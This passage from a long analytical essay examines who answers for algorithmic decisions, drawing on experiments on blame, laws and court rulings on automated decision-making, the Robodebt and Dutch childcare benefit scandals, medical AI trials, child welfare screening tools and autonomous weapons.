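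The human delegate took most of the blame in Zurich and hardly any in Germany, probably because the Zurich delegate chose to be selfish while the German one only got a puzzle wrong. A bail tool's errors are more like wrong answers to a puzzle than selfish choices, so the German experiment is the closer comparison for a judge who relies on such a tool.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) examines people who, like judges, receive advice but make the choice themselves. Onlookers punished selfish behaviour less if the person had followed selfish advice than if she had received no advice, and more if she had gone against advice to be generous. They considered a selfish person more responsible when the advice came from an AI rather than another person, but punished her equally in both cases. This supports the idea that a judge is blamed less if she follows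 a recommendation and more if she departs from it. However, selfish people in an experiment know they are taking something from others, while a judge who trusts a bad forecast may not know she is doing harm.

Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people shared a decision about dividing money with either another person or a machine. How responsible and guilty participants felt did not differ significantly between the two. A judge who signs sixty orders in a morning might still come to feel that the machine is deciding, and a short experiment would be unlikely to detect this.

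### Whether people want a human being to decide

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, report nine studies of driving, parole, medicine and war. In the first, 242 people in the United States and Canada read about a new car in which either the driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions. On a five-point scale of acceptability, the driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The difference was 1.6 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. In the second study, people also found it less acceptable for a machine to decide on parole than for a human to do so.

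Bigman and Gray found that people preferred a human to make medical and military decisions even when told that the machine's decision had a good result, which suggests that they don't object to machines only because they expect worse decisions. Telling participants that the machine was more expert reduced the aversion only when its advantage was especially obvious. Feier and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people sometimes prefer a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm outperform a human.

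Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making moral decisions partly because machines seem unable to think or feel fully. Participants who doubted that a machine had these abilities found its decisions less acceptable, and this doubt statistically accounted for part of the aversion. But the aversion did not shrink when Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling. Either the lack of feeling matters less than they suppose, or their description of a feeling machine didn't convince participants.

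Limiting the machine to an advisory role reduced the aversion. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared four degrees of delegation to a machine in stories about predictive policing, school admissions and placing refugees. Participants rated fully automated decisions the least fair, and gave the highest ratings to decisions in which a machine made a prediction but a human remained heavily involved. So the public may be most comfortable with adopted recommendations, the arrangement in most courts that use risk tools, at least if the judge does more than approve the recommendation.

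People's objections to a machine judge may depend on how it conducts a case. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. According to the National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023), the scenarios concerned a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and the party or defendant lost in each. The "human-AI fairness gap" narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. According to a summary from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA, 2024), these two changes together might even eliminate the gap.

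Chen and colleagues conclude that people sometimes find proceedings before an AI judge just as fair as proceedings before a human judge. But human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions. If people find an AI judge with a hearing only as fair as a human judge without one, a court could still do better by having human judges listen. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, however, judges generally set bail before the defendant had a chance to speak. An AI system that asked a defendant there about his missed court date might well seem fairer to him.

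A hearing might make a decision seem fairer without making it so. Suppose the man who missed court because of the flood explains this to a chatbot, which thanks him, summarises his account accurately and leaves his score at 0.7. He may feel that the court listened, but his explanation had no effect. The same can happen with a polite judge who has already made up her mind. Asking people how fair a hearing seemed can't show whether it could have changed the result.

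People who expect judges to be prejudiced may be more willing to accept an algorithm. In 2021, Bigman, Gray and colleagues reported four studies in the United States and Singapore in which reminding people of racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes made them more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first. This fits McCallum's argument that the alternative to a biased machine is often a biased judge. The studies don't show that people who face discrimination prefer machines in court, and the offenders Dhami worked with preferred human judges. Feier and colleagues also cite evidence that discrimination by an algorithm outrages people less than the same discrimination by a person. If so, a biased tool might remain in place longer than a biased judge because fewer people would complain about it.

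People who read a story about parole have nothing at stake in it. A defendant might think that machines shouldn't decide such things and still want one to decide his case if it would lower his risk of needless detention.

### From blame to responsibility

None of these answers settles who is responsible, because people often blame others for matters of luck. In Zurich, a decider who delegated to the die lost 2.98 points on average if it produced the unfair split and 0.56 if it produced the fair one, though she had done the same thing in both cases. Some philosophers accept that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves, but few would say that a computerised die made her five times as blameworthy. Likewise, equal blame for a judge and a program in a survey doesn't show that the program could understand an accusation, and if most people blamed the flooded man for his own detention, they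 would be wrong.

Public opinion can still affect how well a court works. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Tom Tyler showing that people who see official procedures as fair are more likely to regard the government's actions as legitimate and to obey the law. If a county replaced judges with software, defendants who distrusted the software might therefore miss more hearings. The software would then underestimate the risk of missed hearings, because it learned from defendants whose cases had gone before a judge. The county would have to regain defendants' trust or accept more missed hearings, even if their distrust was unreasonable.

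Expecting blame also changes what deciders do. When the Zurich deciders could delegate, 80 per cent of groups ended with the unfair split if receivers could not punish, compared with 39 per cent if they could. The chance to delegate hardly weakened this effect, since the figure was 38 per cent when deciders could be punished but could not delegate. (Each version had only 32 to 36 groups.) But the delegate in Zurich was a person who could lose points himself, which gave him a reason to be fair that software does not have. If a county wants the threat of blame to keep its detention decisions careful, it has to make sure that the officials who choose the tool and set its threshold expect to answer for the results.

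## What the law requires, and who answered when automated decisions failed

A county can write into law that its officials must answer for a bail tool. Many legislatures and courts have tried something similar, but their requirements differ. A rule may require an official to sign off on a machine's output before it takes effect. It may require the official to consider the case herself. Or it may require that there be a person who can be sanctioned for a bad decision. A judge who signs sixty recommendations in a morning without reading the files meets the first requirement but not the second, and whether anyone can discipline her for it depends on other laws.

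### European rules

France has one of the oldest rules. Article 2 of its data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from using an automated profile of a person or his personality as the basis ("pour fondement") for any decision that involved assessing human behaviour. For administrative and private decisions, it barred such a profile only as the sole basis ("seul fondement"). So a welfare office could rely partly on a profile, but a criminal court couldn't base a sentence on one at all. An amended version is now Article 47 of the same law.

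On a strict reading, the French rule requires more than human judgement. A judge who studied a COMPAS score and then based her sentence on it would break the rule even if she had made up her own mind. The accuracy of the profile makes no difference. The 1978 law gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them, which helps a defendant get an answer, but the article on court decisions names no one he can hold to account.

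The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is weaker on this point but covers much more. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Criminal investigations and prosecutions are covered instead by a separate directive, which has a similar but looser rule.

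Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk's signature were enough to take a decision outside that category, any organisation could avoid the rule by having a clerk sign. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that the person involved must consider the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it refuses a loan. By that reasoning, if judges almost always followed a bail tool's advice, producing that advice might count as the decision, even though a judge signed the order. Article 22 therefore requires human judgement unless one of its exceptions applies. Regulators can fine an organisation that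 breaks it, but the article doesn't make any particular person answerable for the decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 14 separately requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble adds that final decision-making in courts "must remain a human-driven activity".

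These provisions are meant to secure human judgement, but they directly require only that somebody be in a position to exercise it. Article 14 does not require the court to check whether the overseer's changes improve the decisions, and most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did not improve decisions with their changes. Companies that break the rules face fines, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a court might pay nothing. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for courts and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published in The National Law Review in July 2026.

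### State v. Loomis

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, and the best-known ruling comes from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty there to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. A COMPAS report rated him a high risk, the judge mentioned this at sentencing, and Loomis received six years in prison. According to Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action*, he appealed on the grounds that the score relied on group data instead of his own circumstances and that the manufacturer kept secret how it was calculated.

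In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of risk scores. A score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must explain the other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". These rules require human judgement, and recorded reasons as evidence of it. An appeal court can overturn a sentence that lacks these reasons, but the ruling creates no sanction for the judge.

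Because a sentence must have independent support, the score seems to add nothing if the burglar's record and conduct already justify two years in prison, and the judge may not use it to make up the difference if they don't. The court avoided part of this difficulty by allowing scores for narrower purposes, such as finding low-risk offenders who could be spared prison and setting the conditions of probation, but not for deciding how severe a sentence should be. In Loomis's own case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, a claim that is nearly impossible for a defendant to disprove.

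The court set much stricter requirements for the judge than for the tool. Nobody had yet checked COMPAS against a Wisconsin population, and the court did not require a check before the tool was used. Instead, it required a written warning to judges that mentioned the missing check, the manufacturer's secrecy, the studies suggesting that COMPAS rated too many minority offenders as high-risk, and the need to keep updating the tool as populations change. A judge who reads that a tool may be biased still doesn't know whether to lower a score of 8 to 7 or to 4. Studies have also found that cautionary instructions have a limited effect on human oversight, according to a Verfassungsblog post (2025) about international human rights tribunals.

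Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges the arrangement after *Loomis* by three conditions of accountability taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what the responsible party did, that party must have to justify its conduct to a competent body, and the body must be able to impose consequences. Trade secrets block much of the information about COMPAS. The judge has to give reasons for each sentence, but when COMPAS makes a mistake, neither the manufacturer nor the state has to explain it in any organised forum. There are occasional consequences, as some places have restricted or abandoned such tools after criticism. Rost's rating of accountability as "strained" is one analyst's judgement, but the lack of a forum is a matter of fact.

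### China, India and the United Nations

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion stating that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI results only as a reference and may decline the assistance, and whoever decides the case bears final responsibility. That responsibility covers both making the judgment and facing sanctions for it, since under reforms dating from 2015 Chinese judges remain responsible for the quality of their cases for life. But the same opinion encourages software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge who may face questions about a wrongful ruling decades later could find such a warning hard to ignore.

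India is considering stricter rules. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published a draft of its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* for public comment. According to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*, the court later accepted comments until 15 July, and the rules will bind a court only once the responsible chief justice brings them into force there. The draft bans "Risk Scoring" for any purpose in court, including predicting flight risk or reoffending and assessing bail eligibility. It also bans reaching any judicial outcome through an algorithm alone, and no authority may relax either ban.

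Like the French rule of 1978, the ban on scoring makes accuracy irrelevant, but it goes further because an Indian judge could not use a score even as one consideration among many. She would still have to predict, unaided, whether a defendant will return for his trial, since that is part of deciding on bail. If a tool could spare 300 people a year from needless detention, the ban would give up that benefit to ensure that judges never defer to a score. For other work, such as translation and scheduling, the draft instead directs courts to presume in favour of AI.

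The draft also provides that when an officer makes a decision with AI assistance, accountability "shall rest exclusively upon such officer". She may not excuse a bad decision by pointing to the system's output or its opacity. The draft therefore requires a person who can be sanctioned, as well as one who exercises judgement. According to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*, the Supreme Court had already treated the matter as one of discipline. When a trial court relied on precedents that an AI system had made up, the Supreme Court called this "misconduct" and refused to treat it as an ordinary error. A higher court corrects errors on appeal, but misconduct can have consequences for the judge.

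It is less clear that the officer alone should bear the burden. She did not choose the software, and she may have had no time to test it. Elsewhere, the draft requires committees of judges to approve each system after an assessment, and it describes suppliers as accountable for how their systems perform. But a defendant with a complaint would first read that responsibility rests "exclusively" with the officer. Elish calls this kind of position a moral crumple zone. The draft also lets the officer skip verifying an AI output if she records her reasons in writing, which gives her a little more freedom but makes it even easier to blame her afterwards.

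International bodies have issued non-binding guidance. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 Brazil's government was using ChatGPT to analyse cases and judges in Argentina were using language models to summarise their decisions, mostly without formal standards. UNESCO responded with guidelines for courts, launched in London in December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, they contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and the ability to audit systems. Their aim, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, is to improve efficiency without undermining human judgement. The guidelines therefore call for human judgement and a clear allocation of responsibility, but leave any sanction to national law.

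Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in her report to the General Assembly, *Independence of judges and lawyers*, that the existing human right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge" (United Nations, 2025). She adds that judges themselves must be responsible for adopting any technology that might affect their decisions, so a justice ministry could not install a bail tool on its own. A rapporteur's reading of a treaty is influential but doesn't bind states, and even a judge who never questioned the software would satisfy the literal requirement of access to a human judge.

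### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks lawmakers are protecting the wrong thing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he observes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined a right to a human decision or clearly justified it. He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict well. These include welfare claims and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing, but not most trials.

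Huq tests four possible justifications for a right to a human decision. One is that people decide more accurately across a whole population. Whether they do depends on the people and the machine, and where the machine is more accurate, the right entitles each person to the worse predictor. Another is that someone facing a decision should be able to take part and offer reasons. Many human decisions don't allow this either, as the mid-Atlantic bail hearings show. A defendant can also submit a statement to a machine, though the machine may do nothing useful with it.

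People also object that machines treat them as members of a group rather than as individuals, though a judge who thinks "men with three missed hearings tend to miss a fourth" is also generalising from a group, usually from fewer cases. Finally, automated decisions might harm society beyond the person concerned, for example by shifting power towards those who run the systems. Huq concludes that none of the four objections justifies a general right to a human decision.

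He also questions whether any decision is purely a machine's, since people choose what a tool predicts, collect its data and set its threshold. In his view, people are always involved at some stage, so a claim to a right to a human decision is about when they get involved. The chief judge who sets a threshold for her county gets involved earlier than a judge who reads each file.

His examples show that insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding dangerous water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it found such pipes far less often. But the case of Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, shows how a person can catch an automated system's mistake. Her application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and a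 conscientious official looked into it and found the error.

Huq would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce and which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. Those protections are essential because statistical calibration is easy to achieve and can be worthless. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 defendants would reoffend. A tool that gives every defendant a risk of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who would reoffend from those who wouldn't. Even a much better tool could be wrong about the man kept from court by the flood, because his record contains a false absence. He needs the right to correct that record more than he needs calibration.

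Huq accepts that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements. But choosing the threshold for detention is as morally charged as anything a court does, so his exception seems to cover the bail decision, even if a machine may make the prediction it relies on. Huq could answer that a legislature can weigh the harms in advance, so that the machine only applies the result. That would preserve his position, but people would still have to make the moral decision when they set the policy.

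*Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human being") gives a different reply. It argues that the fair-trial articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already require a human judge, and that states should make this explicit. It points to qualities such as reasoned judgement and empathy. This argument is strongest for trials, which Huq mostly leaves out. American law may offer something similar, since Huq himself remarks that if the right to a jury stops a judge from taking over the jury's work, it should also stop a machine.

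Probably the best reply is the practical one that a defendant can tell whether a person heard him but not whether a tool is well calibrated, because that takes data on thousands of other people, which the government or a company holds. Catherine Taylor needed somebody who could look at her file that week, and an audit the following year would have come too late to get her housing. Huq recognises that enforcing the right he proposes would take regulators as well as lawsuits. Until those regulators exist, a right to reach a person with the power to change the decision may be worth having even if that person is less accurate on average. For most high-volume decisions, though, this argument may support only a right to complain to a human being after a machine has decided.

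### Robodebt

Welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show how such protections can fail. Australia's system was unlawful and often wrong, and the Dutch authorities broke the law while enforcing a rule that severely punished small mistakes. These cases are evidence about whether anyone answers when a system goes wrong. They can't settle whether an accurate machine should decide, because neither system was an accurate predictor that people rejected for being a machine.

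The Australian government began the scheme now called Robodebt in 2015 and largely automated it the following year. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only their total earnings over a longer period, often a year. The software divided the yearly figure evenly into 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the government asked the person to explain. If the person couldn't produce old payslips or didn't respond, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

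An invented case shows why this went wrong. A woman works for half the year, earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging turns her $26,000 into $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the software concludes that she was overpaid by

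13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $5,525.

She owes nothing. The tax office's figure and hers were both correct. The mistake was to assume that her earnings were steady, which is least likely to be true of people who move on and off benefits.

Before automation, officials sometimes averaged incomes, but a person usually checked the file. Automation removed most of this checking and left people on benefits to prove that they owed nothing. According to the Federal Court's 2021 settlement judgment, the government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000 of them.

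In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the courts, and it went on raising debts against other people. The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato's case was before the Federal Court. People who persisted did get a human decision, and it was often correct, but these decisions had no effect on the policy.

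The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied.

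The sanctions were much milder than the findings. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those still employed received penalties such as fines or demotion. Those who had left, including both department heads, could not be penalised beyond having the findings published. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it. It announced in February 2025 that it would investigate them, after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

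Taxpayers paid for the rest. The government refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million after evidence from the royal commission led to a new claim. The A$587 million in compensation averages about A$1,350 for each of 433,000 people. Liability worked fairly well in this case, though late, but accountability worked badly.

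Under Huq's proposal, a court could have asked how often averaged debts were correct and stopped the scheme within months, without finding anyone to blame. But somebody would have had to make the department, which had avoided much easier questions for three years, produce the figures.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people made the final decisions throughout. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and wanted to catch fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. The officials did not learn why the model had chosen a particular family.

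A high score did more damage because the authority read the law as all or nothing, so small mistakes could have large consequences. If a mother received €10,000 over a year and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. If it suspected fraud, it might also refuse to let her repay in instalments. Many families lost their savings, and some lost their homes. The model selected people for examination, and officials then applied the harsh rule to them. Officials also caused much of the harm by investigating whole childcare agencies and treating every parent who used them as a suspect, which had little to do with the model.

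Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the administrative courts, which had enforced it. The highest of those courts, the Council of State, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law only in October 2019 and later admitted that it had waited too long. Human judges who heard individual cases and gave reasons, as defenders of human judgement would want, ruled against the parents for years.

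Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte's party won the election that March, and by January 2022 he was prime minister of a new government. Two ministers left office permanently over the affair, one in 2019 and one in 2021. The finance ministry had reported its own tax officials to prosecutors, who decided in January 2021 that there was no case for a criminal investigation. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory processing of data on nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved public money from one part of the state to another. Each recognised victim could claim at least €30,000, far more than most Australian victims received, but many of the Dutch victims waited years for a full assessment of their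 losses.

A right to a human decision would have given the Dutch parents little, because they already had one. Nor would a right to a calibrated model have helped them much, since even a perfectly calibrated model could have sent families who had made small errors to officials who demanded all the money back. The parents needed a proportionate rule, and someone who would listen and had the power to change the rule. The public control over algorithms that Taylor demands would not have protected them or the Australians, because public servants and elected ministers were in charge of both schemes.

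Both countries had people who were responsible on paper from the start, including ministers, heads of department, courts of appeal and the officials whose names were on the letters. Answers finally came from documents obtained through lawsuits, journalists and official inquiries with the power to question ministers under oath. Green's objection that oversight rules let agencies shift blame to the last official in line applies here. A rule like India's, which holds only the officer who used the system accountable, would have applied to the clerk who signed a mother's repayment order but not to the people who decided that €300 should cost her €10,000.

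## Medicine, child protection and war

Neither the Dutch mother who had to repay €10,000 nor the man in jail because of a flood had asked for what the state did to them. A patient usually goes to a doctor because she wants help, so she may care less about who decides. Four questions help show whether the case for a responsible person extends beyond prison: does the act serve or burden the person it affects, can that person consent to it, is there a fact that the decision-maker can get right or wrong, and does the act express a judgement on that person?

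### Doctors, machines, and doctors with machines

A biopsy or the later course of a disease often shows whether a diagnosis was right, and researchers can give an AI system to some doctors and not others. The largest recent trial, MASAI, involved about 106,000 Swedish women who came for breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the image, or two if the score was very high.

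In the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI caught 81 per cent of cancers, compared with 74 per cent for standard screening, with about the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76), though this difference could be chance. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone.

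Trials of language models mostly use written cases. In "From Tool to Teammate" (2025), Everett and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 70 clinicians. Those who used traditional resources averaged 75 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who worked with a model that gave its opinion first and 82 per cent for those whose model gave its opinion after theirs. The model alone scored 90 per cent, not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who used it.

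Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a similar trial in 2025 on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Among 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. Experts had to write the marking scheme, because no later event shows that a treatment plan was the best one. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with other doctors.

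Microsoft researchers report the most lopsided result in "Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" (2025). Their system asked questions and ordered tests in 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its most accurate version correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of them. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of the cases, but the researchers did not let them search the internet or consult colleagues. All the patients were also seriously ill, so the study did not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

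Advice can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on models when they shouldn't have, which resembles automation bias. Doctors can also influence a model's advice, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. If a doctor tells a model that she suspects pneumonia and it agrees, she learns less than she would if a colleague agreed after examining the patient without knowing her opinion.

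Researchers increasingly have to arrange for doctors to work without AI. In a trial for *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose, including commercial medical AI. The third condition is probably closest to the care patients will get.

### The patient's choice and the doctor's answer

Suppose that at a hypothetical clinic, an AI misses 10 of every 100 early tumours, and the doctors, who may overrule it, miss 14. A patient might reasonably want the AI's diagnosis. If she has a tumour, she needs to know, and having someone to answer for a missed diagnosis won't help her much. A defendant could make a similar argument for letting a more accurate AI decide bail, but the patient's argument is stronger because she bears nearly all the harm of a mistake herself. She can also refuse any treatment that follows,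 whereas a court must also consider the defendant's possible victims.

The opposing view is that treatment needs a clinician who answers for it. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, consider a doctor who uses an AI system as a second opinion on breast cancer. She and the system disagree about one patient because she copied the patient's history wrongly, and about another because the system misread the image. Both conflicts should end once somebody finds the error. With a third patient, she sees no cancer and the system flags an early one, but neither has made an identifiable mistake. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement if she can understand how the system reached its result.

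They think the doctor should then decide, because only she can take responsibility, and they call this her "prerogative to be wrong". She must still have reasons for rejecting the machine's diagnosis, as she would for rejecting a colleague's, even if she is willing to accept full responsibility for the outcome. If she consults the system, follows it and turns out to be wrong, she remains responsible but may deserve less blame than a doctor who never consulted it.

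Kempt and colleagues worry that without such a prerogative, a doctor who expects people to compare her success rate with the machine's may stop proposing rare diagnoses, or may wait for the machine's answer and agree with it. That would waste any knowledge she has that the machine lacks. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* similarly argues that disagreement can be epistemically valuable, presumably because it gives people a reason to re-examine the case.

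This is a good argument for having a doctor answer for the patient's care, but a weaker one for giving the doctor the final say on the diagnosis. In the invented clinic, letting doctors decide means that four more tumours in every 100 are missed. The doctor could instead tell the patient that she and the system disagree, explain why, and let the patient choose between a biopsy and waiting. The patient would then have both the machine's prediction and a doctor who can defend her own advice.

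Choosing a treatment, like deciding on bail, requires judging how much each harm matters, but in medicine the person who will suffer the harms can often make that judgment. Suppose two women, a pianist and a retired teacher, each have a 30 per cent chance that their cancer will return, and a drug would halve that chance but might leave their fingers numb. The pianist may refuse the drug and the teacher may accept it, and both may be right. A doctor or perhaps a machine can help them think through the choice, but neither needs to make it for them.

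Consent doesn't cover all of medicine. An unconscious patient can't consent, and a patient who loses the last intensive care bed to someone else hasn't agreed to that. When a hospital or an insurer uses a tool to refuse treatment, the patient's position is much closer to a defendant's, and he has similar reasons to want a person to review his case and answer for the refusal.

### Calls about children

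In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, anyone who fears that a child is being abused or neglected can call a hotline. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending someone to investigate. An investigation may save the child, but it burdens the parents, who can't refuse it, and the child is often too young to consent. Screening in a call doesn't mean the parents have been judged to have done wrong, though they may well feel accused.

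The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It uses records about the people connected with a call, including records of past child welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child, one model estimates the probability that officials will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call. The tool converts these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score among the children. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", although a worker can still close it if a supervisor approves.

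Both predictions are partly about what other people will do. Officials decide whether to remove a child from home, and a neighbour may make a second call because he or she dislikes the family. Whether the child is in danger is a matter of fact, but the tool predicts events that correspond only roughly to that danger.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a technical fault to find out whether workers followed wrong scores. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low, though usually not by much. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared both versions with what the workers did, using data on 11,802 calls.

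Workers paid attention to the tool but did not obey it blindly. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the label on screen, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. If the label had triggered investigations automatically, every family labelled by mistake would have been investigated.

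Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and for 15 per cent of the others. The workers had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

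De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons for this success. Workers heard about the call and could look up the original records, which still had the correct information where the tool had zeros. They had also learned to do the job without a score. The study couldn't test these explanations separately. Workers who start after a tool arrives may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

The study also used the tool's own corrected score as its main standard. It therefore shows that people can catch a tool that has gone wrong, but not that they predict better than a tool that works. Defenders of human judgement might hope for more, but the man kept from court by the flood needed someone to catch that kind of error. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges, by contrast, made things worse when they overrode their tool. The difference may be partly because zeros in a database are easier to find than a mistaken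 estimate of a stranger's future.

A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), covered four years of decisions. If workers had followed the tool, the share of Black children screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said that they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits. Removing the workers would therefore have changed the results in another way, though a smaller gap isn't proof of better decisions, since the workers may have screened out children who were in danger.

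### Who decides to kill

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without requiring anyone to approve the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where. The strike harms the person it hits rather than serving him, and he can neither consent beforehand nor appeal afterwards.

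Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that killing requires human judgement. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make decisions to kill acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He holds that, however well machines perform, people have a duty not to let one start using lethal force unless a human has judged that use legitimate, "in each and every case".

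Part of his argument is about what the law of war requires. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and a civilian loses protection while directly taking part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's guidance, an act counts as taking part only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Applying this guidance requires understanding what people are doing and why. A man digging beside a road at night may be laying a bomb or repairing a pipe, and a man who shoots at a soldier may be defending his family against an unlawful attack.

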